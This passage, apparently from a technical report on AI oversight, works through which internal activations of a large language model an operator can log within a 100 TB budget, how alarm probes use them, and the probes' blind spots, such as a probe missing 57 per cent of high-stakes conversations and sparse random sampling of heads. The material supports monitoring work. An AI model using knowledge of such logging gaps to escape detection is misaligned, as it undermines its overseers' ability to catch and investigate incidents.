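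Saved scores can't replace replay, however. Others can use Gao's published archive to recompute the reported results, including the false-alarm rates, from stored predictions. They can't use it to test a new probe, because they can't regenerate the activations behind those predictions from it.

Replay also can't trigger a live alarm, because the alarm needs a score before the action happens. Nor does replay work if the operator has deleted the conversation or retired the weights, and outside investigators may not have access to either.

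### An example of a storage budget

An operator who can't rely on replay has to choose which activations to store. The following split is an illustration, and no experiment has shown that its proportions are good. It assumes the same 80-layer model, a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and a storage limit of 100 TB, or 100,000 bytes per token.

A head's output takes much less space if the operator saves it before the output matrix mixes it with the others. At that stage it is 128 numbers, or 256 bytes, so the outputs of 64 heads take as much space as one layer of the residual stream.

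| What to store | Average bytes per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layers 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 65,536 | 65.5 TB |
| The 64 heads with the highest importance scores | 16,384 | 16.4 TB |
| 64 heads chosen at random from the other 5,056 | 16,384 | 16.4 TB |
| Residual stream at every layer, for one conversation in 1,000 | 1,311 | 1.3 TB |
| Total | 99,615 | 99.6 TB |

The four fixed layers get most of the space because they don't depend on anyone's guess about which components matter. They also contain some information about the layers in between. The stream is a running sum, so subtracting its value at layer 20 from its value at layer 40 gives the total that layers 21 to 40 added. An investigator can see from this that something unusual happened in that range, but not which component caused it, and two opposite contributions could cancel. Rounding also loses some detail.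 For a massive activation of about 2,600, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 16 apart, so small contributions to that entry disappear.

To help investigators narrow down a cause, the operator could rank heads by ablation effect on a broad set of inputs, giving extra weight to large effects so that heads with rare functions have some chance of inclusion. For an alarm, ranking heads by probe accuracy on validation data would be better. The two rankings may have little in common, so if the log must serve both purposes, the operator could include the top 32 heads from each.

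The random heads are meant to show what the ranking misses, but 64 is a small sample. If 50 of the unranked heads were relevant to an incident, the chance of having recorded at least one of them would be 47 per cent. If only five were relevant, it would be 6 per cent. Choosing a new random set every week would cover all the unranked heads in about a year and a half, but the operator would have only a week of data on each. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the ranked ones would make them a fairer control, but the operator would never record heads in other layers.

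Storing every layer for a random sample of one conversation in 1,000 lets researchers study any layer, but the sample will rarely include a particular incident. The operator could also store every layer for each conversation that triggers an alarm. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes and the alarm uses the probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained, these extra records would take up about 14 TB. The probe would miss 57 per cent of the high-stakes conversations, so the extra records can't replace the random sample.

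The operator can test whether the ranked heads are worth their share of the storage. One way is to stage a set of incidents, leave some of them out when building the ranking, and then train one probe on the ranked heads and another on the random heads, with the same amount of data per token. The operator could then compare how many of the held-out incidents each probe catches at the same false-alarm rate. The operator could also give investigators the record of either the ranked heads or the random heads and ask them to find a cause that the operator already knows. If the ranked heads do no better than the random ones in either test, the operator could use their 16.4 TB to log a fifth layer of the residual stream instead.
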